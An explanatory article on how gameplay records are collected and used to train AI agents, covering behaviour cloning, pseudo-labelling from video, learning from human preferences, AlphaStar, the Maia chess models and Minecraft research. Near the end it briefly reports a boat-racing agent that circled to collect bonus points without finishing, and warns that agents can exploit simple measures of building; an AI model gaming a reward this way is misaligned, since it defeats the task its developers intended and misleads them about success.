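# Games and virtual worlds as sources of human behaviour data for AI agents

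## What gameplay records contain and how agents learn from them

A gameplay record is data saved from a person playing a video game. It contains what appeared on the screen, often the buttons the person pressed, and sometimes the position and health of everything in the game world. AI agents are programs that repeatedly observe a situation and act in it. Developers train them on gameplay records because games supply many examples of people pursuing goals. Most of the resulting agents play games, but some developers want the skills to transfer beyond games. *D2E* (2025) uses play on desktop computers as a stage in training robots and other embodied systems.

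Gameplay records are attractive largely because they cost less to collect than robot demonstrations. Demonstrating a task to a robot takes a robot, a supervisor and a fresh set-up for every attempt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AceAction-5M* that a game runs on the same machine that takes the player's input, so software can log the picture and the controls together.

The methods agents use to learn from gameplay records predate the large datasets of the 2020s. Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, names ALVINN, a neural network of the late 1980s that steered a vehicle, as an early system that learned by copying a person. The formula for learning from people's comparisons dates to 1952 and comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The quantity of recorded play grew in the 2020s. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, trained a Minecraft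 agent on about 70,000 hours of online video, and Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, released more than 8,300 hours of human play with the players' inputs.

### What a record holds

The richest records come from replays. A replay is a file from which a game can reconstruct a whole match, and Ma, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Esports World Model Dataset*, show how much a researcher can get out of one. They took replays from StarCraft II (a strategy game for two opponents), Dota 2 (a battle between two teams of five) and Counter-Strike 2 (a team shooter), ran them through the games' own software, and saved what each player saw. Alongside the video they extracted these streams, which share one clock within each match:

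| | StarCraft II | Dota 2 | Counter-Strike 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player views | 2 per game | 10 per match | up to 10 per round |
| Inputs | commands to units, camera moves | orders to units, with the player who gave them | buttons, view angles, raw mouse movement for part of the collection |
| Game state | units each player could observe, resources, upgrades | complete state of every entity | position, velocity, health, armour, weapon, money |
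| Events | which units died, the outcome | every message the game generated, with a log of the fighting | hits and kills, planted bombs, the end of each round |
| Clock steps per second | 22.4 | 30 | 64 |

The game state can include much that the player didn't know. A StarCraft II player sees a small part of the map at a time, and an enemy building that goes out of sight stays on the player's map as a snapshot, even after the building is gone. A policy trained on the complete state gets information the human had to guess, so some sensible human moves, such as scouting, will look like wasted time.

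Gameplay records can also include language. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) describes recordings of pairs of people in a simulated house called the Playhouse. One person set tasks and asked questions, the other carried out the tasks and answered, and the recordings included their dialogue. In competitive games, much of the talk happens over voice chat. When the voice chat runs in a separate program, as it often does, the replay doesn't include it.

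The player's inputs are the most important part of a gameplay record for training an agent. Zhang and colleagues store which keys and mouse buttons the player was holding and how far the mouse moved in each direction, 16 or 20 times a second depending on the recording's source. Each entry is an action label, which is the key press, mouse movement or controller input that goes with a frame of gameplay.

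Ordinary internet video has no action labels. A viewer can see that a car slowed down but not whether the driver braked, let go of the accelerator or brushed a wall. Baker and colleagues note that most of the web's material on games and computer use lacks these labels. They list chess, Go and StarCraft as rare exceptions, where online platforms had already collected large datasets that included the actions.

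### Copying the player

People supply training material as demonstrations and feedback. A demonstration records what a person saw and did at each moment of a task. Feedback is a person's judgement of an agent's behaviour, such as which of two recordings is better. People can give feedback on a task they cannot do themselves, as long as they can recognise when an agent does it well.

The simplest use of demonstrations is behaviour cloning. The developer trains a policy, the rule or model by which an agent picks an action from what it observes, to predict the action a person took in the same situation. Write o₁, …, oₜ for what the player had seen up to moment t, aₜ for what the player then did, and π for the probability that the policy assigns to that action. Training adjusts the policy to make this sum, taken over all the moments in the data, as large as possible:

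Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Papers often flip the sign and speak of minimising the negative log-likelihood, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) does. It is the same thing.

Suppose ten players reach a fork in a path and all see the same screen. Seven go left and three go right. If the policy gives "left" a probability p, the log-probabilities of the players' choices sum to 7 log p + 3 log(1 − p). With natural logarithms, the sum is −6.93 at p = 0.5, −6.11 at p = 0.7 and −7.65 at p = 0.9. It is highest at p = 0.7, the only point where its slope, 7/p − 3/(1 − p), is zero. The clone therefore goes left seven times in ten, whatever the players' reasons were. Always going left (p = 1) would make the sum minus infinity, because the policy would give zero probability to the choice three players made.

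Data from more players at the same fork would only make the 0.7 estimate more precise. A more informative observation could change the result. For example, if the players who went left were the ones low on health, and the health bar is on the screen, the clone can learn to go left when health is low.

Cloning needs only gameplay records, whereas the main alternative, reinforcement learning, needs a score. The agent tries things out, and training strengthens whatever raises the score. Someone has to extract that score from the game, which usually limits the work to one game, and the resulting agents can beat any human but play quite unlike one, according to *Pixels to Play* (2025).

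### How small errors compound

A clone can predict human actions very well and still play badly, because it is trained only on situations that human players reached. When it plays on its own, a small mistake can put it in a situation that isn't in the data, where its next prediction is worse, and the mistakes compound.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if the clone errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. The chance of at least one slip is at most Tε, and after a slip every remaining step, up to T of them, may go wrong. At five decisions a second, one minute of play has T = 300 steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the clone would make 0.3 mistakes a minute on average if errors had no effect on later steps,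 and 90 in the worst case.

Their experiments show the effect in two games. In the first, a clone trained on a human's kart driving kept falling off a track that floats in space. More laps of human driving didn't help, because the laps were much alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. In the second, a clone learned Super Mario Bros. from a planning program that always jumped well ahead of an obstacle. The clone would end up stuck against the obstacle, because its data had no examples from that position.

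Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developer lets the clone play, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation the clone reached, adds those answers to the data and retrains the clone. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. The method requires an expert who is available during training, and a developer working from records of finished matches cannot go back and ask the players what they would have done from a slightly different position.

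Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning with the logarithmic objective above can avoid the worst case and keep the loss growing only in proportion to the length of the task. This holds if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the policy is flexible enough to represent the expert's rule, and one rule serves for every time step. If the expert's choices vary, the loss can grow quadratically again unless mistakes are easy to recover from. A model trained on ten people who split seven to three at a fork is in effect learning from one expert whose choices vary, so the proof of proportional growth applies only partly to human play.

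A recent test fits the more pessimistic view. Malyshau trained a small model to imitate human players, using about 475 hours of play from Quake, a 1996 shooter, and ran it forty times for two minutes each on the first level. It got through the opening stretch every time but never finished the level. Thirty-three runs ended in death, and the videos repeatedly show the agent fixated on a nearby wall or on water. Longer training improved its predictions of unseen human play, but the agent got less far in a trial of four runs. Malyshau calls these results consistent with drift, not proof of it. The model was tiny, its policy trained for 3.3 minutes, and the human players may have disagreed about which way to turn out of a corner.

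Scale and human corrections seem to help agents learn. Yue and colleagues report that their best model plays a variety of 3D games at a level competitive with people. Their training data includes human corrections, which Malyshau puts at less than 1 per cent of the labelled play.

### Recovering inputs from video

Behaviour cloning needs action labels, which most video lacks. An inverse dynamics model can supply them by inferring each action from the frames before and after it. It estimates p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, o_T), where T is now the last frame of the clip, while a policy can use only the frames up to oₜ. The later frames make the action much easier to identify. Predicting a jump requires guessing what the player intends, but once the character has left the ground, it is clear that the player pressed jump.

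The developer first records a modest amount of play with its inputs and trains the inverse dynamics model on it. The developer then runs that model over a large stock of unlabelled video to infer the players' actions. Ordinary behaviour cloning uses these inferred actions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were recorded inputs. *D2E* added 1,055 hours of YouTube gameplay from twenty games in this way.

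Pseudo-labels go wrong in systematic ways. Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Keys*, trained a model to recover five keys in the racing game Trackmania. Overall accuracy was 93.8 per cent, but players hold the forward key so much of the time that a model can do well by guessing it. The F1 score, which balances missed presses against false ones and reaches 1 for a perfect model, was lower, at 0.92 for accelerating and 0.69 for braking. Braking in mid-air has no immediate visible effect, so the model missed it. When a car was stuck against a barrier, the camera's motion made reversing look like driving forward.

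This model did only slightly better than a cloning model that predicts the next key without seeing the future. Pillai and colleagues suspect that their model had partly learned what players usually press in a given situation. If so, some pseudo-labels describe the average player instead of the one in the video, and a policy cloned from them loses the variety that made the extra video useful. They trained on only about 25 minutes of Trackmania, so a larger model should do better, though size alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. By their account, the far larger *D2E* model got 63 per cent of keyboard inputs right in one game outside its training data and 28 per cent in another.

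### Learning from judgements

Feedback takes a different path into the agent. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and asked which was better. From the answers they fitted a reward model, which assigns a number to each moment of behaviour. Let R₁ and R₂ be the totals for the two clips. The model's probability that a person prefers the first is

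P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

This is the logistic, or Bradley-Terry, formula, and it depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the formula treats each answer as a noisy sign of underlying strength. Training picks the rewards that make the judges' answers most probable, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent to collect as much of the learned reward as it can.

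Suppose judges compare a clip of going left at the fork with a clip of going right, and seven in ten prefer left. The fitted reward for going left is then higher by log(7/3), about 0.85. An agent that maximises this reward goes left every time, unless its developer adds something to keep its behaviour varied. The clone, which learned from people who split the same way when playing, goes left only seven times in ten.

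Judging is also quick. The judges in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per comparison, and between 30 minutes and five hours of their time was enough for a task. People can also use comparisons to teach an agent behaviour that they can recognise but can't perform, such as a backflip by a simulated robot with an unfamiliar body.

Longer, more open-ended sessions are harder to compare, because two five-minute sessions with different tasks and conversations have little in common. DeepMind's team therefore asked raters to watch one session at a time and mark the moments when the agent made progress or went backwards, which produced about 5.1 million marks. A positive mark between two moments counts as a preference for the later one, and the same logistic formula applies. The team had first trained an agent by cloning the behaviour of people playing in pairs. On a test of placing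 one object next to another, further cloning had stopped helping, but adding the reward learned from the marks roughly doubled the success rate. The team also had people take over the agent's character when it was failing and then hand it back, which yields corrections that recordings of ordinary human play lack.

### Four routes to the data

Developers get hold of play by four routes, and the route largely decides which of these methods are open to them.

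The first is an archive that a platform already keeps. Game companies store matches so that players can watch them again, and they collect telemetry, the data that a game sends to its operator while people play. These archives can be huge, and they can record players' exact actions and who won. *EgoCS-400K* (2026) drew more than 10,000 hours of first-person video, with keyboard and mouse signals, from replays of over a thousand professional Counter-Strike matches. But a developer who trains an agent on an archive has no control over which games were played or who played them.

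The second source of gameplay records is volunteers who let researchers record them, usually on a server or with software set up for the purpose. The best-known example is MineRL, a Minecraft dataset with more than 60 million pairs of game state and human action.

A developer who pays people to play can choose the game, the task and the recording equipment, and can ask for corrections later. For *GameHorizon Suite*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 experienced players and recorded 5,000 hours of play across 21 games. The recordings contain 411 million keyboard and mouse events, or about 23 per second. The researchers recorded players directly partly because pseudo-labels, which are actions inferred by a model, can differ from what players actually pressed.

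The fourth route is to use recordings that people made for other purposes, mainly videos they uploaded for an audience. These recordings are the most plentiful source but have the worst labels, so developers either infer the players' inputs or look for videos that display them. *NitroGen* (2026) used the second method, collecting 71,000 hours of video in which the player's controller appears on screen.

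A single dataset can combine these routes. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Tencent, combined about 2,150 hours of play by full-time staff, who had consented to the recording, with about 2,100 hours of Counter-Strike from match recordings they found online. They also added parts of two earlier datasets, including 113 hours of Minecraft play that OpenAI had gathered for VPT four years earlier.

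## StarCraft II and online chess: match archives kept by the platforms

AlphaStar and Maia both learned from matches that a platform had already stored, but they were built for different purposes. AlphaStar is an agent that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built to win at StarCraft II. It first copied human players and then trained until it could beat nearly all of them. Maia is a family of chess models that predict which move a person will make, including mistakes.

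### The two archives and their terms

Blizzard Entertainment makes StarCraft II and runs its ladder, the official system that pairs players of similar strength for ranked matches. The original StarCraft had no central way of collecting replays, according to the paper *StarCraft II* (2017). In *The StarCraft II API Has Arrived*, Blizzard announced software that lets a program control the sequel, along with a pack of anonymised replays of one-against-one ladder matches. Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017) expected the collection to grow from 65,000 matches to more than half a million, but Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) put the public total at about 20 million in *AlphaStar Unplugged*.

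Anyone who downloads these replays must accept Blizzard's AI and Machine Learning License. According to the download instructions, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms (a directory of open-source software), the password for the files is "iagreetotheeula", and typing it counts as agreement. *SC2ReSet*, a collection of StarCraft II tournament replays, points users to the same licence.

Players must accept a different contract, the end-user licence agreement (EULA), before they can use the game. The EULA gives Blizzard the right to obtain non-personal data from a player's connection to its platform, while a separate privacy policy covers personal information. Mathieu and colleagues state that the replays in the packs contain no personal information about the players.

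Players had a more direct choice about whether to play against the finished agent. When AlphaStar came to the European ladder in 2019, Blizzard told players in *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that they would face it only if they pressed an opt-in button, and could change their minds at any time. The button did not cover the replays AlphaStar had already learned from. Ganti reported in *StarCraft II Players Can Now Play Against DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI* that DeepMind would use the replays of the matches against AlphaStar in its research.

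Chess has a much more open archive. The free chess site Lichess had published 7,949,495,674 rated games of standard chess by the end of June 2026, in one file per month. Each record contains the players' usernames and ratings, the moves and the result, and records since April 2017 also include the time left on the clock after each move. Lichess' *standard-chess-games* (2024), a copy of the archive on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, carries the CC0 licence, under which the publisher gives up its copyright as far as the law allows, so anyone may copy, change or sell the data without asking.

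Blizzard removed player names from its StarCraft II match files and required a licence to access them, while Lichess left usernames in its chess files and set no conditions. *Matilda* (2026) notes that a model can recognise individual players from their games, so removing the usernames would not fully hide who they are.

### AlphaStar: human play as a starting point

A StarCraft II agent chooses from roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and it must take thousands of steps before it learns whether it won. An agent that learns only by trial and error gets stuck. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training steers it away from aircraft before it learns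 when they are useful.

DeepMind's team therefore started with behaviour cloning. They took 971,000 replays by players with a matchmaking rating above 3,500, the top 22 per cent, and trained a policy to predict each action. From each replay they also extracted a summary of the player's strategy, which they called z. It had two parts: the order of the first 20 buildings and units the player made, and a list of the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared in the match. The policy learned

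π(aₜ | sₜ, z)

where sₜ is everything the player had seen and done up to that moment. Given a z, the clone predicts what a player with that plan would do next. The team blanked z in a tenth of the training cases, so the clone could also play without a plan.

The team then trained the clone a little more on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. In matches where both sides played Protoss, one of the game's three races, this raised its win rate against a strong built-in opponent from 87 to 96 per cent. On the public ladder the clone reached an average rating of 3,699, above 84 per cent of players. This is a good result for imitation alone, but the rating is only about 200 points above that of the weakest players in the main training set.

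The agent then trained with reinforcement learning against earlier versions of itself and against other agents that trained to find its weaknesses. It received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Human data still influenced this stage, because each agent began as a copy of the clone and was penalised whenever its action probabilities moved away from the clone's. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they move apart. If the clone goes left at a fork seven times in ten, an agent that always goes left is penalised there, so it keeps the habit only if going left wins enough extra matches to outweigh the penalty.

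In part of the training, the main agents also received a strategy summary, z, from a randomly chosen human replay and earned extra reward for following it. For the opening, the reward depended on the edit distance between the human's build order and the agent's, which is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If the human built two workers, then a depot, then a barracks, and the agent did the same with only one worker, the distance is one. For units and upgrades, the reward depended on how many entries differed between the human's list and the agent's. In other matches, the agent was free to choose its own strategy.

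After 44 days of this training, AlphaStar reached ratings between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on the race it played. That put it above 99.8 per cent of the roughly 90,000 active ranked players on the European server.

### What happened without the human data

Vinyals and colleagues also measured how much each use of human data contributed. They trained agents in a smaller version of the experiment, with one map and one race, and rated them on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0:

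| How the agent trained | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for moving away from the clone | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

The agent without human data ended up below the game's "very easy" built-in opponent, which scored 418. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the clone when the agent could drift freely, and the penalty for drifting added another 380. Human play seems to have helped more as a constraint throughout training than as a head start. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because the constraint keeps the agent trying the wide range of strategies that people use.

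With the same limited amount of training, an agent that learned from human data became strong, while one that didn't remained very weak. These runs were too short to prove that an agent could never learn StarCraft II from nothing. The human data also seems to have affected the agent's style. AlphaStar could select groups of units more flexibly than a person can, but it didn't appear to exploit this, which the team attributed to its training on human data.

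Mathieu and colleagues later tested how well agents could play if they learned only from the archive, without practice matches. They applied the same rating cut-off to a larger set of replays, which left 1.4 million matches, or more than 30 years of play. Their best agents won 90 per cent of matches against the earlier AlphaStar clone. To build them, the researchers cloned the players, estimated from the recorded results how likely a player was to win from each situation, and used those estimates to improve the clone's choices. Several other methods that had done well on simpler tests did worse than cloning alone, and some agents won no matches against the weakest opponent.

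### Maia: human play as the target

Chess programs do not need human games to win. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, learns by playing against itself, and 12 million games are enough to take it from random moves to superhuman strength. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020), which reports that figure, used human games to study which move a person at a given skill level will play.

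They sorted Lichess games into nine rating bands of 100 points each, the lowest starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. The average rating on the site was 1525. They trained a separate model for each band on 12 million games between players in that band. They left out the fastest games and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, because players in a hurry may move almost at random. They tested every model on 10,000 unseen games per band, skipping the first five moves by each side, which many players have memorised. The score, called move-matching accuracy, is the share of positions in which the model's first choice was the move the person played.

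Maia uses the same type of neural network as AlphaZero but does not search through possible continuations. Search makes a chess program stronger, but it made Maia's predictions of human moves less accurate by 5 to 10 percentage points. Showing the model the previous six moves by each side improved accuracy by about 3 points.

Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine, matched between 33 and 41 per cent of human moves, depending on how far ahead it could search. Leela's best version matched 46 per cent. The Maia models did best on players in or just above the rating bands they had trained on, where they matched between 50.8 and 52.9 per cent of moves. The Maia model trained on players rated 1900 still matched 46 per cent of the moves made by players rated 1100.

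Chess sites usually make an easier opponent by limiting how far an engine looks ahead. An engine weakened this way loses about as often as a beginner but makes different mistakes. All the Stockfish versions predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves, and for players of almost any level, the best predictor among them was one of the strongest versions.

Maia learned to predict some human mistakes. It predicted bad moves less reliably than good ones, but almost always better than Leela did. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict blunders, which they defined as moves that cut a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Given the position, the ratings, the clock and an engine's evaluation, it correctly predicted whether the player would blunder in 71.7 per cent of test cases, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

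### Why a perfect model would still miss

An accuracy of about 50 per cent is better than it looks, because even a perfect model would score far below 100 per cent. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) observes that the same amateur may choose a different move when the same position comes up again. If seven players in ten choose one move and three choose another, and nothing in the model's input separates the two groups, the model's first guess can be right at most 70 per cent of the time. The highest possible accuracy for a whole test set is the average share of the most popular move, and nobody knows that average for positions that occur only once.

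The score also says little about whether a model has learned the split. At 70 to 30, a model that gives the popular move a probability of 0.7 and a model that gives it 1 both score 70 per cent. *UniMaia* (2026), which describes a system for steering human-like chess models with written instructions, also uses the average probability that a model assigned to the human's move. If p is the model's probability for the popular move, this measure equals

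0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

Suppose 70% of players choose one move and the rest choose another, and a model plays the popular move with probability p. Its expected accuracy is highest at p = 1, where it ignores the minority's move. Perplexity, which *Learning to Imitate with Less* reports alongside accuracy, is best at p = 0.7, because it is calculated from the same log-probabilities that behaviour cloning maximises. The difference matters when the model plays as an opponent, because a model that always picks the most popular move is less varied than a group of people.

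### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later models merged the rating bands and added information about the game. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained Maia-3 on Lichess games from January 2023 to July 2025. This one model covers every skill level by blending two sets of numbers, one for a very weak player and one for an engine-strength player, according to the player's rating. On its scale of 0 to 5,000, the blend for a player rated 1,500 is 70 per cent the weak set and 30 per cent the strong set. The model also takes the seven previous positions as input.

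Monroe and colleagues compared the models on 884,049 positions from Lichess games played in 2022:

| Model | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Allie treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a text. It has more than four times as many parameters as Maia-3. Maia-3 improved on the first Maia by 5.5 points in six years. The ceiling is unknown, so this could be a small part of the possible improvement or most of it.

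Some of the progress comes from giving the models more information. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that uses the clock and the earlier moves. It matched 55.23 per cent of players' moves in Lichess games with longer time limits, while a version given only the position matched 47.61 per cent. Otter's score cannot be ranked against the 53.25 per cent reported for Maia-2, which was measured on Maia-2's own test, or against Maia-3's 57.1 per cent, because the Otter and Maia-3 tests used different kinds of games and sampled player ratings differently.

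Other work tries to predict the moves of one particular player. According to *Matilda*, an early attempt needed at least 5,000 games per player and raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points, while a 2025 method called Maia4All works from about 20 games. But *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that further training Maia-2 on individual players improved its average accuracy by only 0.5 per cent, and treats this as a sign that move matching is a poor measure of personal style.

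### Winning and predicting need different records

Training an agent to win and training a model to predict human moves call for different choices about whose games to keep, and those choices change whom the trained model represents. DeepMind's team discarded the lower 78 per cent of players and finished the cloning on wins alone, because an agent that copies losing habits will lose. Maia needs to reproduce those habits because its goal is to predict the moves people make. Monroe and colleagues resampled their games so that weak and strong players counted equally, since most Lichess games come from the middle of the skill range.

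Player ratings can be used as model input for different purposes. Mathieu and colleagues gave their StarCraft II agents each recorded player's rating during training, then set it to the highest value in matches so that the agents would play as well as possible. Maia-3 also takes ratings as input, but its users set them to match the people whose moves they want to predict.

*Chessformer* offers the closest comparison, because Monroe and colleagues used nearly the same network design to imitate human players and to play as strongly as possible. They trained it on human games to make Maia-3. A version trained on Leela's games against itself made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer chess cup. Since the designs were so similar, the training games account for most of the difference between Maia-3's humanlike play and Leela's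 superhuman strength.

Developers training an agent to win can stop using human records once the agent produces better games itself. In chess, an agent can train without human records from the start, while in StarCraft II, human records remained useful throughout AlphaStar's training. Predicting how people play always requires human records, because only they show what people do.

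## Minecraft: volunteers, paid players and online videos

Minecraft is a game about gathering materials and building things in a world made of blocks. Each new world has a different landscape, and the game has no overall goal or winner. Players decide whether to dig for diamonds, keep sheep or build a house. Researchers could download archives of StarCraft II and chess games, but they had to collect Minecraft data themselves. From 2019 on, they recorded volunteers, hired players, inferred players' inputs from online videos and paid people to judge how well agents had done.

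Much of this research measures progress by what an agent can make, because most items in Minecraft require other items first. A player hits a tree to get logs, turns the logs into planks and builds a crafting table from the planks. At the table the player can make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone, and turn the stone into a stone pickaxe that can mine iron ore. After smelting the ore in a furnace, the player can make an iron pickaxe and dig for diamonds.

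### Volunteers on a public server

*MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019) describes a public Minecraft server that the researchers listed where players usually look for servers. Players first consented to anonymous recording on a web page, under a university ethics procedure. They then installed a plugin that copied every message between their game and the server. The researchers could use these messages to reconstruct what a player had seen and done, or to replay the session with different graphics.

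Players could choose among six tasks: using a compass to walk to a target, chopping wood, and obtaining an iron pickaxe, a diamond, cooked meat or a bed. They earned in-game currency in proportion to their score. The server also offered ordinary survival play, in which players start with nothing and set their own goals. In this mode, they earned currency only for time spent, because rewarding particular achievements would have imposed the researchers' goals on them.

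The first release held more than 500 hours of play from 1,002 sessions, sampled 20 times a second. It included the screen image and the player's inputs, inventory, health and chat messages. Most of the task recordings show expert play, which Guss and colleagues defined by the completion times of people with at least five years of Minecraft experience.

They tested the value of the recordings by training simple agents on the easier tasks, with a reduced set of ten actions. The table gives each agent's average over its best 100 attempts in a row:

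| | Chopping wood (maximum 64) | Finding the target (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Median human player | 64 | 100 |
| Behaviour cloning | 43.9 | 4.2 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from human play | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone, better of two methods | 3.7 | 0 |
| Random actions | 3.8 | 1.0 |

Only cloning learned to chop wood, and no method could reliably find the target. Guss and colleagues suspect that the long delay between an action and its consequences causes much of the difficulty. An agent that walks into deep water, for example, drowns only many steps later.

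### Hired players and 70,000 hours of video

Online video offers far more than 500 hours of Minecraft play. Baker and colleagues, at OpenAI, estimated that they could collect more than a million hours of it. These videos lack the players' inputs. Recording even 70,000 hours of new play with inputs would have cost $1.4 million at the $20 an hour that OpenAI paid its players. Their method, Video PreTraining (VPT), instead used a much smaller amount of paid play to train an inverse dynamics model, which then predicted the inputs missing from the videos.

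The researchers advertised on the freelancing site Upwork for people to play Minecraft, kept applications open for a day and picked ten applicants at random, adding more later. The advertisement promised that the recording software would collect nothing unrelated to Minecraft. At first the contractors simply played as they normally would. Later they also got specific tasks, such as collecting as much wood as possible. The software saved every frame with its key presses and mouse movements, and filed each player's recordings under an invented name such as "grumpy-amethyst-chipmunk". The published results are based on about 4,500 hours of this play, which cost about $90,000.

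The inverse dynamics model was trained on 1,962 of those hours. It takes in 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds, and estimates the keyboard and mouse input at each frame. On play outside its training data, it got 90.6 per cent of key presses right and accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in mouse movement. The model has few frames on one side to work from near the start or end of a clip, so the team ran it on overlapping clips and kept only the estimates for the middle half of each.

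To find videos, the team ran searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and dropped results whose titles or descriptions mentioned games consoles, multiplayer or other unwanted material. About 270,000 hours of video remained, but many videos showed a streamer's face, a channel logo or another game mode. Crowd workers sorted 8,800 sample frames into clean and unclean at one cent per label, and the team trained a classifier on these labels to filter the videos. That left about 70,000 hours.

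The inverse dynamics model then labelled this video, and a policy with half a billion parameters learned by behaviour cloning to predict the labels. This training took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

### What the clone copied

Players' idle moments made the cloning harder. People press nothing in 35 per cent of moments, perhaps because they are waiting for something in the game or have stepped away. Early clones often pressed nothing 95 per cent of the time, so the team deleted the idle moments from the training data.

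People also press keys in combination. Suppose half the players in some situation move forward while attacking, and the other half move left while dropping an item. A model that predicts the four keys separately gives each one a probability of one half. It produces each of the two human combinations with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, and the other seven times in eight it does something no player did. Baker and colleagues had their model choose a whole combination at once, from more than 8,000. In a comparison, a model that predicted the keys separately collected and crafted similar amounts but was idle far more often.

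The finished clone could chop trees, make planks, swim, hunt animals and climb by jumping and placing blocks beneath itself. In an hour of play it made 0.19 crafting tables on average, while the human contractors made 5.44.

In a series of mostly smaller clones, those trained directly on up to 1,000 hours of the contractors' play made no crafting tables, and tables appeared only with more than 5,000 hours of training data. The inverse dynamics model needed far less data. Agents trained on its labels got better as the model's own training data grew to about 100 hours of recorded play, but hardly improved beyond that. A hundred hours of play cost $2,000, so OpenAI probably bought much more play than it needed.

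The team then trained the agent further by imitation on two narrower sets of recordings: about 3,000 hours of online video from the first minutes of a new world, and about 420 hours in which contractors had ten minutes to build a basic house. After training on the online video, the agent made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as before but did not learn to make anything new. After training on the house-building recordings, it made 213 times as many, and it also made wooden and stone tools. The house-building recordings had a set task and the players' real inputs, and the experiment does not show which of these helped more.

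### Practising for diamonds

Baker and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to train the agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. They wrote the reward by hand, giving points for each item along the way and more for later ones. An agent that started from random actions never reliably collected logs. Getting one log takes 60 attack presses in a row, and an agent that randomly presses attack half the time does that about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

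Agents that started from the clone did much better. The best one started from the version with extra training on early-game video and then practised for about 1.3 million episodes, or more than twenty years of play. Baker and colleagues compared it with people who had the same goal:

| Item obtained within ten minutes | Agent | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
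| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

This was the first report of an agent making a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. As with AlphaStar, the agent needed a penalty for behaving differently from the model trained to imitate human players. Without it, the agent never got past making crafting tables. While learning to chop trees, it probably lost the skills from the videos that it would need later in the game, before they could earn it any points.

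### Tasks without a written reward

Minecraft records every item a player obtains, so a programmer can write a reward for getting a diamond pickaxe, but the game has no record of whether a house suits the village around it. The BASALT contest (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost Lifelike Tasks), which ran in 2021 and 2022, concentrated on tasks like the house, where the game doesn't record success. The contest proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), asked for agents that learn what to do from people instead of from a predefined reward.

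The contest had four tasks, each with a short description in English. Three were to find a cave, to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, and to build a pen next to a village house and shut two animals of the same kind inside. The hardest was to build a new house in the style of the village without damaging the village.

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how an agent in a boat-racing game, given a hand-written reward that did not capture the goal, learned to go round in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the race. Simple measures of house-building have the same weakness. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) released the competition's data in *BEDD* and found that people building a house right-clicked about 180 times, mostly to place blocks. They warn against training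 an agent to raise such counts, because an agent can easily exploit them.

Contestants could learn from recordings of people doing the tasks. OpenAI paid 20 contractors $20 an hour to make most of them, all of whom had already worked on other Minecraft recordings. Milani and colleagues count 13,928 videos totalling 361 hours. They class 95 per cent of the attempts as successes, but this means only that the player chose to end the recording and did not die or run out of time, and they did not check the quality of every house.

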